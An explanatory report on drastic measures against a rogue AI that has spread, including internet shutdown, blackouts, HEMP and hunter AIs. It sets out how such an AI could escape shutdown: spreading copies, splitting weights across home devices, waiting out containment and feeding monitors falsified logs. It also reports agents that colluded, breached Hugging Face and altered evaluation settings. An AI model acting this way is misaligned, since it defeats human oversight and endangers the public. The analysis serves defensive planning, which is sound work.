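# Last-resort measures against a rogue AI that has already spread

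## What a rogue AI is and what last-resort measures are meant to do

A last-resort measure against a rogue AI is a drastic action that a government might take to stop an AI system that has escaped human control and spread to many computers. The five main candidates are shutting down the internet, cutting off electricity, destroying data centers, setting off nuclear explosions above the atmosphere to damage electronics, and releasing other AI systems to find and disable the rogue one. All of them could hurt the people who used them, some very badly.

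The usual reply to worries about runaway AI is "Just turn it off." President Trump made a similar point, quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), when he said people will "always have something to stop them." Quite often the reply is correct. Fortune (2026) reported the case of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) behave. Her own agent started deleting her emails in bulk and ignored repeated instructions to stop, so she cut it off, which stopped it. A company can do the same with a model that runs on its own servers. To stop a model running locally, "You literally unplug a cable," says Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US think tank RAND, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*

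In both cases the owner knows where the AI is running and controls those machines. The reply fails if either condition is missing. Large commercial models already run across several data centers at once, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out, and an AI trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Knowing where the AI is running may not help if the owner refuses to act. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while officials were still seeking a court order. Vermeer, who was relaxed about the local case, told Hall that doing the same thing worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do."

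### Weights, copies and loss of control

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly the parts of the model's network act on one another, and so largely determine what the model produces from a given input. Moving the model means moving that file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, described as the largest model then open for anyone to download and run. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive, though running the model takes far more hardware than storing it.

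A copy is one running instance of an AI. A stored copy is a file of the AI's weights on a disk, and it does nothing until a person or program loads it. Switching off a machine ends the copy running on it but leaves the stored copy intact, which is a problem for nearly every measure on the list.

An AI is entrenched when it runs in so many places that stopping it in one does not stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts hostile incidents by how entrenched and how capable the AI is. A highly capable AI that has only just escaped still depends on a few identifiable machines, so ordinary methods can work for a short time. Fairly simple self-copying agents spread over cloud servers and home devices are hard to remove because there are so many of them. The worst case is an AI that is both capable and entrenched, which would foresee attempts to contain it and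 prepare for them.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. A rogue AI is a system that causes such an event. The definition does not require the system to be malicious or to have an inner life.

Other definitions of loss of control differ. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, include any situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss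 of Control* (2026) argues that the literature rarely explains what control is, and that people could lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps with great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Last-resort measures belong to the bounded degree, because a deviation does not justify them and a strict loss of control leaves nobody alive to order them.

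In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents still failed at long tasks and had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings. That judgment was out of date by July, when OpenAI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was still much less serious than a globally entrenched AI, and Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

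### The scenario in the RAND paper

Vermeer's paper, which RAND published in November 2025, deals with a much worse scenario, in which a rogue AI has spread around the globe or soon will. It also assumes that someone has already established that the AI poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. The AI might be deeply integrated with key systems, able to act in the physical world as well as online, and able to keep going without human maintainers. These are strong assumptions, especially the last, but they suit the paper's purpose because only a threat of that size could justify the damage the responses would do.

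Vermeer considers only responses that could conceivably have global reach and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. The paper examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools.

The tests exclude cutting power to particular data centers and network segmentation (walling off parts of a network from the rest) because both are too local. A footnote also excludes physical strikes on power or computing facilities, and high-powered microwave weapons, which damage electronics with intense bursts of radio energy. Vermeer thought both would be hard to scale up to the whole world, but calls the examination behind that conclusion "cursory." The paper also does not cover attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI.

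This filter is sensible enough for an American emergency planner, but it does not settle which measures deserve study. The internet shutdown passes the second test only loosely, since Vermeer doubts that it would work unless other countries agreed in time. A local measure also gains global reach if enough governments take it at the same time, and Vermeer concedes that planning before the crisis could make coordinated local, regional and national responses available. Power cuts and the destruction of data centers therefore stay on the list of five.

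### The ladder of responses

Other responses would be tried before any last-resort measure. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists six steps in order of escalation and identifies who would have to act at each one.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
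| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
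| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect the site | Carriers, internet exchanges, the operator of the building | A single missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site going, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Grid disconnection comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise step. Colgan and colleagues illustrate the escalation with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The license gives the original developer no operational control over the adapted agent, so rung 3 is unavailable from the start. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities,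 and creates so many new credentials that no complete list exists, so rung 2 fails. Meanwhile, it feeds the firm falsified logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Colgan and colleagues name four ways the early measures can fail: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the AI has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or the people involved cannot agree quickly enough that control is gone. These failures are not independent, because a capable AI could cause each of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, and a hostile one would aim for all four. They are therefore more likely to occur together than four independent accidents, which would be very unlikely to coincide.

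The evidence about the first rung is mixed. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught only 8 of the attacks every time, and half of the 40 went undetected in all ten runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This claim deserves less weight than the test because OpenAI made it after studying the attack.

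Colgan and colleagues say in a footnote that the ladder is meant for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. If an AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting down the hardware is unlikely to work. The Brown paper covers a dangerous AI in a known building, while Vermeer's covers one that is everywhere, and few cases may fall between the two. Gruetzemacher expects incidents that outgrow a single data center to spread to far more than two or three, since by then they would probably involve many cooperating agents or many copies.

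Last-resort measures begin where rung 4 ends, after the developer, the cloud provider and the site operator have all failed.

### Containment and eradication

A measure can aim at containment, which means stopping the AI from spreading or coordinating while copies of it survive. Or it can aim at eradication, the removal of every running and stored copy. The five measures differ a lot on this point:

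- Shutting down the internet would cut the connections through which copies spread and coordinate, and would leave every existing copy where it is.
- Cutting off electricity would stop the copies in the affected area once backup power ran out, but stored copies would survive on the disks.
- Destroying data centers would permanently remove the chips, along with any copies stored in the same buildings.
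- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, would damage or disrupt electronics and power grids over a wide area, with the aim of eradicating the AI or crippling it.
- A hunter AI would search infected systems for the rogue AI and delete it, while a cruder relative, "digital vermin," would copy itself everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs.

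Containment gives people time to neutralize a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher argues that it is enough to cap the damage and even to begin recovery, but that people cannot safely lift it until they have neutralized the threat. Lifting it earlier "essentially resets the clock" to the conditions before containment. The AI may even have prepared for containment to be lifted. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a rogue AI splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When governments appear to be relaxing their emergency measures, the program reassembles the AI, which can now draw on the lessons of its failed first attempt.

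### How to judge a measure

The first criterion for a last-resort measure is reach, meaning how many of the AI's copies it would affect, including those in countries that refuse to cooperate. Speed matters just as much, and it depends on how quickly the AI can find new machines. A shutdown that takes two days is fast if the AI needs a month to do that, but useless if it needs only an hour.

Certainty is harder to assess. For each option, Vermeer lists the assumptions that must hold for it to work and asks how believable they are. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence that the emergency is real before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, and admits that such confidence may not come quickly.

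People would also harm themselves by using these measures. Vermeer says a HEMP would have to damage the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it damages humanity's ability to survive and keep responding, and the same test applies to all five measures. An AI with good backups could withstand a blackout better than the people who caused it.

Leaders can order a measure on weaker evidence if they can undo it the next morning, since a false alarm then does less harm. But such a measure is also easy to lift too soon. Gruetzemacher compares reversible measures to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading in a crash, and considers them best suited to accidents, where the danger ends once the systems stop reacting to one another. Against an AI that is actively resisting, Gruetzemacher recommends keeping each step in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

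## What a widely spread AI needs in order to keep running

Most last-resort measures work by taking away something the AI needs. A running copy needs AI chips and electricity. It also needs network links to spread or to affect anything outside its building. Eventually, someone has to repair the hardware. How far a measure must go depends on the minimum of each that the AI needs.

### Why running a model takes less than building it

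To train a large model, developers feed it an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjust its weights. Thousands of chips share this work for weeks or months and exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them close together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in H100-equivalents in its *AI Chip Sales* database. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, which came out in early 2023, at once. Each run would therefore use tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

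Running a finished model takes much less work than training one because the weights no longer change. The hardware only has to hold them in memory and pass each request through them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 can hold the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights, with a few more for intermediate results. This is roughly a thousandth of what a GPT-4-sized training run needs.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates a far bigger gap between training an AI and running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI could, by its estimate, use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number deserves little weight because it depends on an old forecast of what such an AI would cost to train. But the reason for the gap also applies to today's models, since a developer pays for training once and nobody has to pay for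 it again to start another copy.

Building the AI would have required a large, conspicuous site, but a few server racks in a rented room could be enough to run it. The number of racks needed is also falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. To the extent that the saving comes from models that need less computation, the same chips can run more copies of an equally capable AI each year.

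### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting chips smuggled past US export controls.

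AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating by then, because new chips take months to install. The total must be much higher now. Epoch expected the stock to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, when it tripled, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that newly added capacity doubles every nine months. But the ownership shares only run to the end of 2025, so they apply to the 20 million total.

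A chip's owner doesn't necessarily know what runs on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, which also rent to other customers, and a rogue AI could be one of them. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AIs recruit people to rent servers and property for them, so that on paper everything belongs to a human business. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably use less than half of the world's AI chips between them, so the companies that know most about AI can't see what runs on much of the hardware. Chip owners can still cut off all their customers at once, so ownership is the relevant figure for a shutdown order, though it doesn't help much in searching for a rogue AI.

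Ownership of the chips is much more concentrated than their location. Five cooperative companies could switch off 71% of the world's AI computing power. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of that power, so soldiers who took control of every site would control less than half. A site may be a whole campus, because Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart. The largest site by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the top five have about 4.4 million in total.

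About 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Even if the US government could switch off every AI chip in the country, more than a quarter of that computing power would still be running abroad, some of it in hardened or unfriendly places.

### How many copies could survive

If all five companies switched off every AI chip they own at the same moment, 5.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents (29%) would remain. At 20 chips per copy, that is enough for 290,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

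The number of chips per copy is the least certain number in this calculation, so the table varies it. The last column is based on the lower estimate of 12 million H100-equivalents actually in operation.

| Chips per copy | What this would fit | Copies left, of 20 million | Copies left, of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small model on a single chip | 5,800,000 | 3,480,000 |
| 8 | A model that fits one standard eight-chip server | 725,000 | 435,000 |
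| 20 | A model the size of Kimi K3 | 290,000 | 174,000 |
| 100 | A model five times that size | 58,000 | 34,800 |
| 1,000 | A model fifty times that size | 5,800 | 3,480 |

These figures are upper limits, because reaching them would require the AI to take over every remaining AI chip in the world, and the chips' owners would notice that their own work had stopped. But with just 1% of those chips, the AI could still run 2,900 copies at 20 chips each.

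The table undercounts in some ways, because Epoch leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and chips from smaller manufacturers. H100-equivalents also measure speed and ignore memory, which often limits how many agents a chip can run. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power by the usual measure grew 2.6-fold.

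A single copy can also work on many tasks in parallel, so the number of agents could be much larger than the number of copies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates from memory shipments how many agents the world's new chips could support. For chips shipped through 2027, Stewart gives the result as 30 to 170 million agents running today's best models at once, or 1.9 billion running a cheaper one. If the five companies still owned 71% of those chips, switching off their share would leave enough for 9 to 49 million agents on the best models, or about 550 million on the cheaper one.

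None of these figures is precise. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* made a similar calculation for one company and got about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

To reduce the AI to fewer than 1,000 copies at 20 chips each, people would have to leave it fewer than 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the end-2025 total. Shutting down the chips of the five biggest owners would achieve 71% of that reduction. The remaining chips are spread over far more owners, some of whom nobody has listed.

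Whether 1,000 or 290,000 copies survive makes little difference to eradication, because one surviving copy with a network connection and some free hardware can start the others again. The number may also matter less than one would expect for the harm the AI could do in the meantime. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel become dramatically more capable.

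### Electricity and network links

A copy doesn't need much electricity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used data centers with 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.1 kilowatts each, so a copy running on 20 chips would need about 22 kilowatts, about as much as 17 average American homes use.

Epoch AI can find the giant data centers from satellite images and building permits. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch, plus cooling. But a load of 22 kilowatts would go unnoticed in an office block or a small factory. Cutting off the AI's electricity therefore requires blacking out whole regions, including the many buildings with no AI in them, and then waiting for the backup generators to run out of fuel.

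A copy of the AI doesn't need an outside network connection to run if all its chips are in one room. Without one, however, it can't spread, receive news, coordinate with other copies, earn or spend money, or control machines elsewhere. It could still influence any people in the same building.

An AI that splits each copy across many weak devices is more exposed to network failures. The devices must pass intermediate results to one another to produce each answer, so a slow connection slows the AI and a broken one stops it. A network shutdown would disrupt an AI scattered over home computers much more than one running in a few well-equipped rooms.

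### What is known about spreading between systems

The best real evidence is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been learning how the scoring worked. OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), adds that five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed evaluation settings there.

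In the incident, agents got around the barriers between them, worked together in large numbers without permission, and entered both their developer's systems and another company's. They did this for a quite petty goal. An agent can end up on computers where nobody wanted it even if it has no wish to survive and no plan against humanity.

None of these findings concerns an agent that moved its own weights to new hardware and started a copy there. An agent can break into distant computers while still running only on its original one, and in that case the original owner can stop it everywhere by switching it off there.

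Laboratory tests of self-copying typically give an agent access to a model's weights and a second machine, then check whether it can get a working copy running. Success shows that the agent can do the technical work, but not whether it could steal closely guarded weights, obtain 20 expensive chips without raising suspicion, or keep the copy running for months while people hunted for it. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but it did not test persistence against a determined search either.

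However, breaking into ordinary computers is becoming cheap. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read a visitor's files and send them out. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, though they thought a stronger model might. Most computers that run a browser have no AI chips and could not run a large model, so they would add little to the number of copies in the table. A rogue AI could still use them to store pieces of its weights, steal passwords or hide its traffic, and people would have to clean them too.

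### Could the AI do without people?

A widely spread AI would still need failed chips and worn-out fans replaced, and power plants fueled and repaired. People do nearly all of this work today. AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. The grid would fail without its staff. Graphics processors, which run most AI, last about five to seven years. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, which depends on skills that engineers learn from one another and rarely write down.

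AI Impacts argues that an AI that tried to learn those skills could not be confident of them without practice, and that people would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying. The AI might instead persuade or force the existing workers to carry on, but it would need nearly all the relevant ones, and there are a great many of them in many countries. A related argument is that an AI would have to build many robots before it could break with humanity, and that robot factories are hard to hide and easy to bomb while under construction.

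In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how many people AI needs. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep growing its own population after every human had died, with robots running the mines, factories and power plants. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is about fifty years, because robots that work in a demonstration tend to take many more years to become cheap, durable and easy to repair. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* similarly notes that robots can't be copied almost instantly like software, because factory workers have to build each one from physical parts.

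Cotra also thinks full self-sufficiency is a late milestone and that earlier ones may matter more. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, it could look for some to coerce and others who would help willingly. Lee doubts the number can fall that low while robots still need help with the last 1% of many jobs, because someone has to be physically present at each mine and each broken cable.

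Other people think this line of argument exaggerates the AI's dependence. They say one working site may be enough, so the AI would not have to keep the national grid going. Solar panels last for decades, and hydroelectric and nuclear plants might run unattended for weeks or months. The world already has so many chips, including unused ones, that an AI would not have to make any for years. In that time it could improve its software, repair robots with salvaged parts and work its way up to manufacturing. On this view, being cut off from the human economy would be a severe setback, but the AI might accept it if the alternative was certain shutdown.

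Some of this is optimistic. Nuclear reactors normally shut themselves down when the grid around them collapses. Solar power is plausible for a small site but takes some space. If panels average a fifth of their rated output, one 20-chip copy needs about 110 kilowatts of panels, which would take a warehouse roof, plus batteries for the night. The site must have chips, a power supply and something that can do manual work all in the same place, and must keep all three working. A few clumsy robots could easily fail somewhere in the long series of repairs needed before they could make the first new chip.

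The belief that the AI dies with the grid also needs strong assumptions, namely that no site has both chips and its own lasting power supply, and that no useful robots or human helpers are within reach. The argument that the AI would therefore not attack at all also requires it to care about its long-term survival, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI with a short-term or badly specified goal might wreck the infrastructure that keeps it running.

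The two sides are partly talking about different lengths of time. Rebuilding an industrial economy from one solar-powered warehouse would take many years, and on present evidence the skeptics are right that no existing AI could do it. Surviving a shutdown of a few weeks is much easier. The AI would need only a site where the power stays on and nothing important breaks, not new chips or a robot workforce. Vermeer's scenario assumes an AI that can keep running without human maintainers, which for a short emergency is less far-fetched than it would seem from Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people.

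Both sides also mostly argue about a world in which the humans are dead. In a last-resort shutdown, the humans are alive and have cut the power themselves. Technicians can refuse to repair the AI's machines, and search teams can look for buildings that still have lights on during the blackout. But the AI needs only a few people to help it, and it can offer them money, threaten them, or pose as an ordinary customer with an urgent repair job.

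## Shutting down the internet

Vermeer examines three ways to contain a rogue AI by shutting down the internet: removing the routes that traffic follows, disabling the system that turns names into addresses, and disconnecting the cables. Engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and nobody owns enough of it to turn it off, so each method would need many organizations in many countries to cooperate.

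### How traffic finds its way

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each run by one organization, such as a phone company, a university or a cloud provider. They find one another through the border gateway protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbors which blocks of numerical addresses it can reach, and the neighbors pass the announcement on.

A network can also withdraw a route. According to *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026), each neighbor then checks the other announcements it has stored for the same addresses. If it finds another path, it switches to that path and announces the change. It passes on the withdrawal only if it has no alternative. Because BGP automatically falls back on any remaining path, people have to remove every path to a destination to make it unreachable.

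The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. To look up a name, a computer sends a query to a server called a resolver, which usually belongs to its internet provider. If the resolver has no answer stored, it queries a root server to find the servers for .org, then queries those to find the servers for example.org, and gets the address from them. The resolver stores each answer for a set time to avoid repeating the query.

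Internet traffic travels through cables. Many networks connect to one another at internet exchange points, while others run private cables directly between their own equipment. Submarine cables join the continents and reportedly carry more than 99% of the traffic between them.

### Withdrawing the routes

A small group of companies known as Tier 1 networks own the main long-distance connections and can reach the whole internet without paying anyone to carry their traffic. If they all withdrew their routes almost simultaneously, Vermeer expects almost the entire internet would become unreachable.

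The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once. There is no official list, but one common informal list has 14 companies, only five of which are headquartered solely in the United States (AT&T, GTT, Lumen, Verizon and Zayo). Most of the others are European, but some are in India and Hong Kong. Other networks might also resist. Vermeer expects monitoring systems to detect such a huge change and probably to trigger automatic rollbacks or filters.

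Vermeer considers bypassing the companies by going through the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses. The registries support a system of digital certificates that networks can use to check whether a route is genuine. Revoking a Tier 1 network's certificate would make other networks reject its routes, but only if they use a security standard called BGPsec, and few do. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested a trial version.

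Even if every Tier 1 network complied, much of the internet would probably still work. In *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, Arnold, He and colleagues (2020) modeled the connections between networks, then removed the Tier 1 companies and any other carriers that the big cloud providers paid. Google could still reach 89.9% of all networks, and Amazon, the lowest of the four cloud providers studied, could reach 82.2%. When Arnold and colleagues also removed the next layer of large carriers, each provider could potentially reach at least 76%. The cloud providers had connected directly to thousands of other networks, and BGP could send traffic over those links without any help from an AI.

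Arnold and colleagues had to infer many of the links from measurements. Google and Microsoft confirmed 85% to 89% of the results for their own networks, but the method also missed some real links. The cloud providers are unusually well connected, but other networks can also do without the backbone. APNIC's *Unpacking a flattened Internet* (2020) reports that 8,374 networks could each reach at least 1,000 others without the two top layers. *Shaping the Internet* (2018) attributes part of this change to exchange points, which let many networks rely less on Tier 1 companies.

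These studies count networks but do not measure how much traffic the remaining links could carry, so the surviving internet might be badly congested. A home network in Peru and another in Poland could also each have a direct link to Google and still be unable to reach each other, because Google does not normally carry traffic between other networks. But an AI running on a rented machine in Google's cloud could receive data from one and send it to the other.

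Vermeer says a route shutdown can work only if the AI cannot set up fast routes through smaller carriers and private networks, and doubts that this condition would hold for a highly capable AI. The measurements from 2020 suggest that it might not hold for a mediocre one either, since many of the routes already exist.

However, the networks that would do most to keep the internet running belong to American companies, which the US government could compel more easily than a carrier in Hong Kong. Three of them, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are also among the five largest owners of AI chips. An order to disconnect their data centers would therefore hinder a rogue AI more than an order to the American Tier 1 companies, and would leave more of the ordinary internet working.

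Vermeer says that making the entire internet unreachable would probably require all of its roughly 200,000 networks to withdraw their routes. Current counts are less than half that. A weekly report on the mailing list of RIPE, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, counted 78,756 networks in the main routing table on June 20, 2026. The ISP Column (2025) counted 83,739 in May 2025, including networks that use only IPv6, the newer type of internet address. Even with the network numbers that registries have handed out but nobody uses, the total would be at most about 116,000.

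Only 11,115 of the networks in the RIPE report carried traffic for others, while the remaining 86% sent and received their own. To prevent most rerouting, people would have to deal with about 11,000 organizations, which is fewer than 200,000 but still far too many for one government to coerce quickly.

A mass withdrawal could also overload routers. Huston explains that a router can process only so many updates at a time and may drop some if it falls too far behind. BGP does not regularly resend old information, so the router may keep advertising "ghost" routes that no longer lead anywhere. The shutdown would then be patchy, and engineers would have to clear up the errors when restoring the internet.

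### Turning off the names

Turning off DNS would require fewer people. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Each root server is a group of machines with the same contents. There are nearly 2,000 of these machines in all, so the operators would have to make the change in many places. Vermeer still thinks DNS might be the easier target.

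It would not work immediately, because resolvers store answers and many network administrators have their own copies of the root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. It could take longer, since the root servers mark their directions to .com and other endings as valid for two days, and some resolvers keep using expired answers when they cannot get new ones. Some resolvers did this on May 5, 2026, when the registry for Germany's .de addresses published faulty security signatures. Millions of addresses became unreachable, but the expired answers reduced the disruption until the registry fixed the mistake.

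A bigger problem is that an AI does not need domain names. It could save the numerical addresses of its copies before the shutdown and connect to them directly. As Vermeer puts it, "DNS is a solution to a human problem." A primitive AI that relied on ordinary websites and cloud accounts might be unable to find them, but such an AI would hardly justify shutting down DNS worldwide. A prepared AI would lose very little, while most people could not open a website or send an email. The easiest of the three methods therefore fails the test that a measure should harm the AI more than it harms the people fighting it.

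### Disconnecting the cables

Disconnecting the physical links would be much harder for an AI to evade. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's development, counts more than 1,500 active exchange points, while the industry database PeeringDB lists more than 1,000 that connect at least two networks. More than 600 submarine cables were active or planned in early 2025. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect all of this quickly enough to matter. Nearly every government would first have to agree to the shutdown, and then thousands of people would have to pull out cables at hundreds of sites around the world.

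But internet traffic is quite concentrated. Exchange points in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of submarine cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. He also quotes an estimate that 50% to 70% of all traffic passed through the data centers of Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016, but that figure is ten years old and deserves little weight now.

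An exchange point may also be impossible to disconnect at a single place. The New York exchange run by the German company DE-CIX extends across at least eight buildings and has more than 110 access points.

Losing a major hub can seriously disrupt one country while the internet elsewhere keeps working. On July 7, 2025, fire broke out in Cairo's Ramses Central building, through which much of Egypt's telecommunications traffic passed. Four people died, phone and internet services were seriously disrupted, and the stock exchange suspended trading. Huston attributes the resulting disturbance in the worldwide routing table to just four Egyptian networks.

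Private links bypass the exchange points, so they would survive an attack on them. Arnold and colleagues report that the cloud providers' data centers communicate over the providers' own worldwide networks, and that by 2020 the providers together owned or leased about half of the world's undersea fiber capacity. Satellite links would still work if submarine cables were cut, though their operators could switch them off. Vermeer concludes that even losing every exchange point would probably slow global traffic but not stop it.

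Disconnection is harder to undo if people damage the cables. Technicians can reconnect an unplugged cable the same afternoon, but a cut submarine cable needs a repair ship, which often takes weeks to arrive.

### What an AI could do with a slow network

A slower network would hinder the AI's spread much more than its coordination. To spread, an AI has to send its weights to the new site, unless a copy is already stored there. The table shows how long sending the weights would take for a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) over an uninterrupted connection.

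| Connection speed | Typical example | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | Data center link | 21 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | Fast office or home fiber | 3.5 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | Good satellite connection | 35 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | Congested satellite or mobile connection | 14 days |
| 1 megabit per second | Very poor connection | 144 days |

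Forcing the AI from the top row to the fourth would make each transfer about a thousand times slower, which could give people the weeks they need. But a human helper could avoid the delay by driving across town with a hard drive, and a smaller model would transfer faster.

A 1,000-word message, by contrast, takes up about 6 kilobytes. Even the connection in the last row could send it in a twentieth of a second. The AI's copies could exchange plans, passwords and warnings over links that people would consider useless, so stopping them from coordinating would require cutting almost every link. The copies might not even need to communicate if they had agreed beforehand on what to do in a shutdown.

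### What national shutdowns have achieved

Governments have shut down their own countries' networks many times. These cases show how quickly a shutdown can take effect and how much traffic still gets through, although none involved a rogue AI.

| | Egypt, 2011 | Afghanistan, 2025 | Iran, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 days | 2 days | Almost 3 months |
| How fast it took hold | About 20 minutes for most networks | In stages, after earlier cuts in several provinces | Traffic dropped sharply on the first morning; nearly all visible machines were gone a day later |
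| What got through | One small provider at first, and dial-up calls to foreign numbers | Some satellite links and radio | Under 1% of normal traffic |
| How service returned | Within hours | Within hours | Suddenly but only partly, with 40% of the year's peak traffic on the first day |

Egypt's providers used the routing method, withdrawing about 3,500 routes shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011. Afghanistan's Taliban government shut down the country's fiber-optic network on September 29, 2025. Mobile phones also failed because calls depended on the same fiber, and airlines canceled flights. UN agencies had to rely on radio and limited satellite connections.

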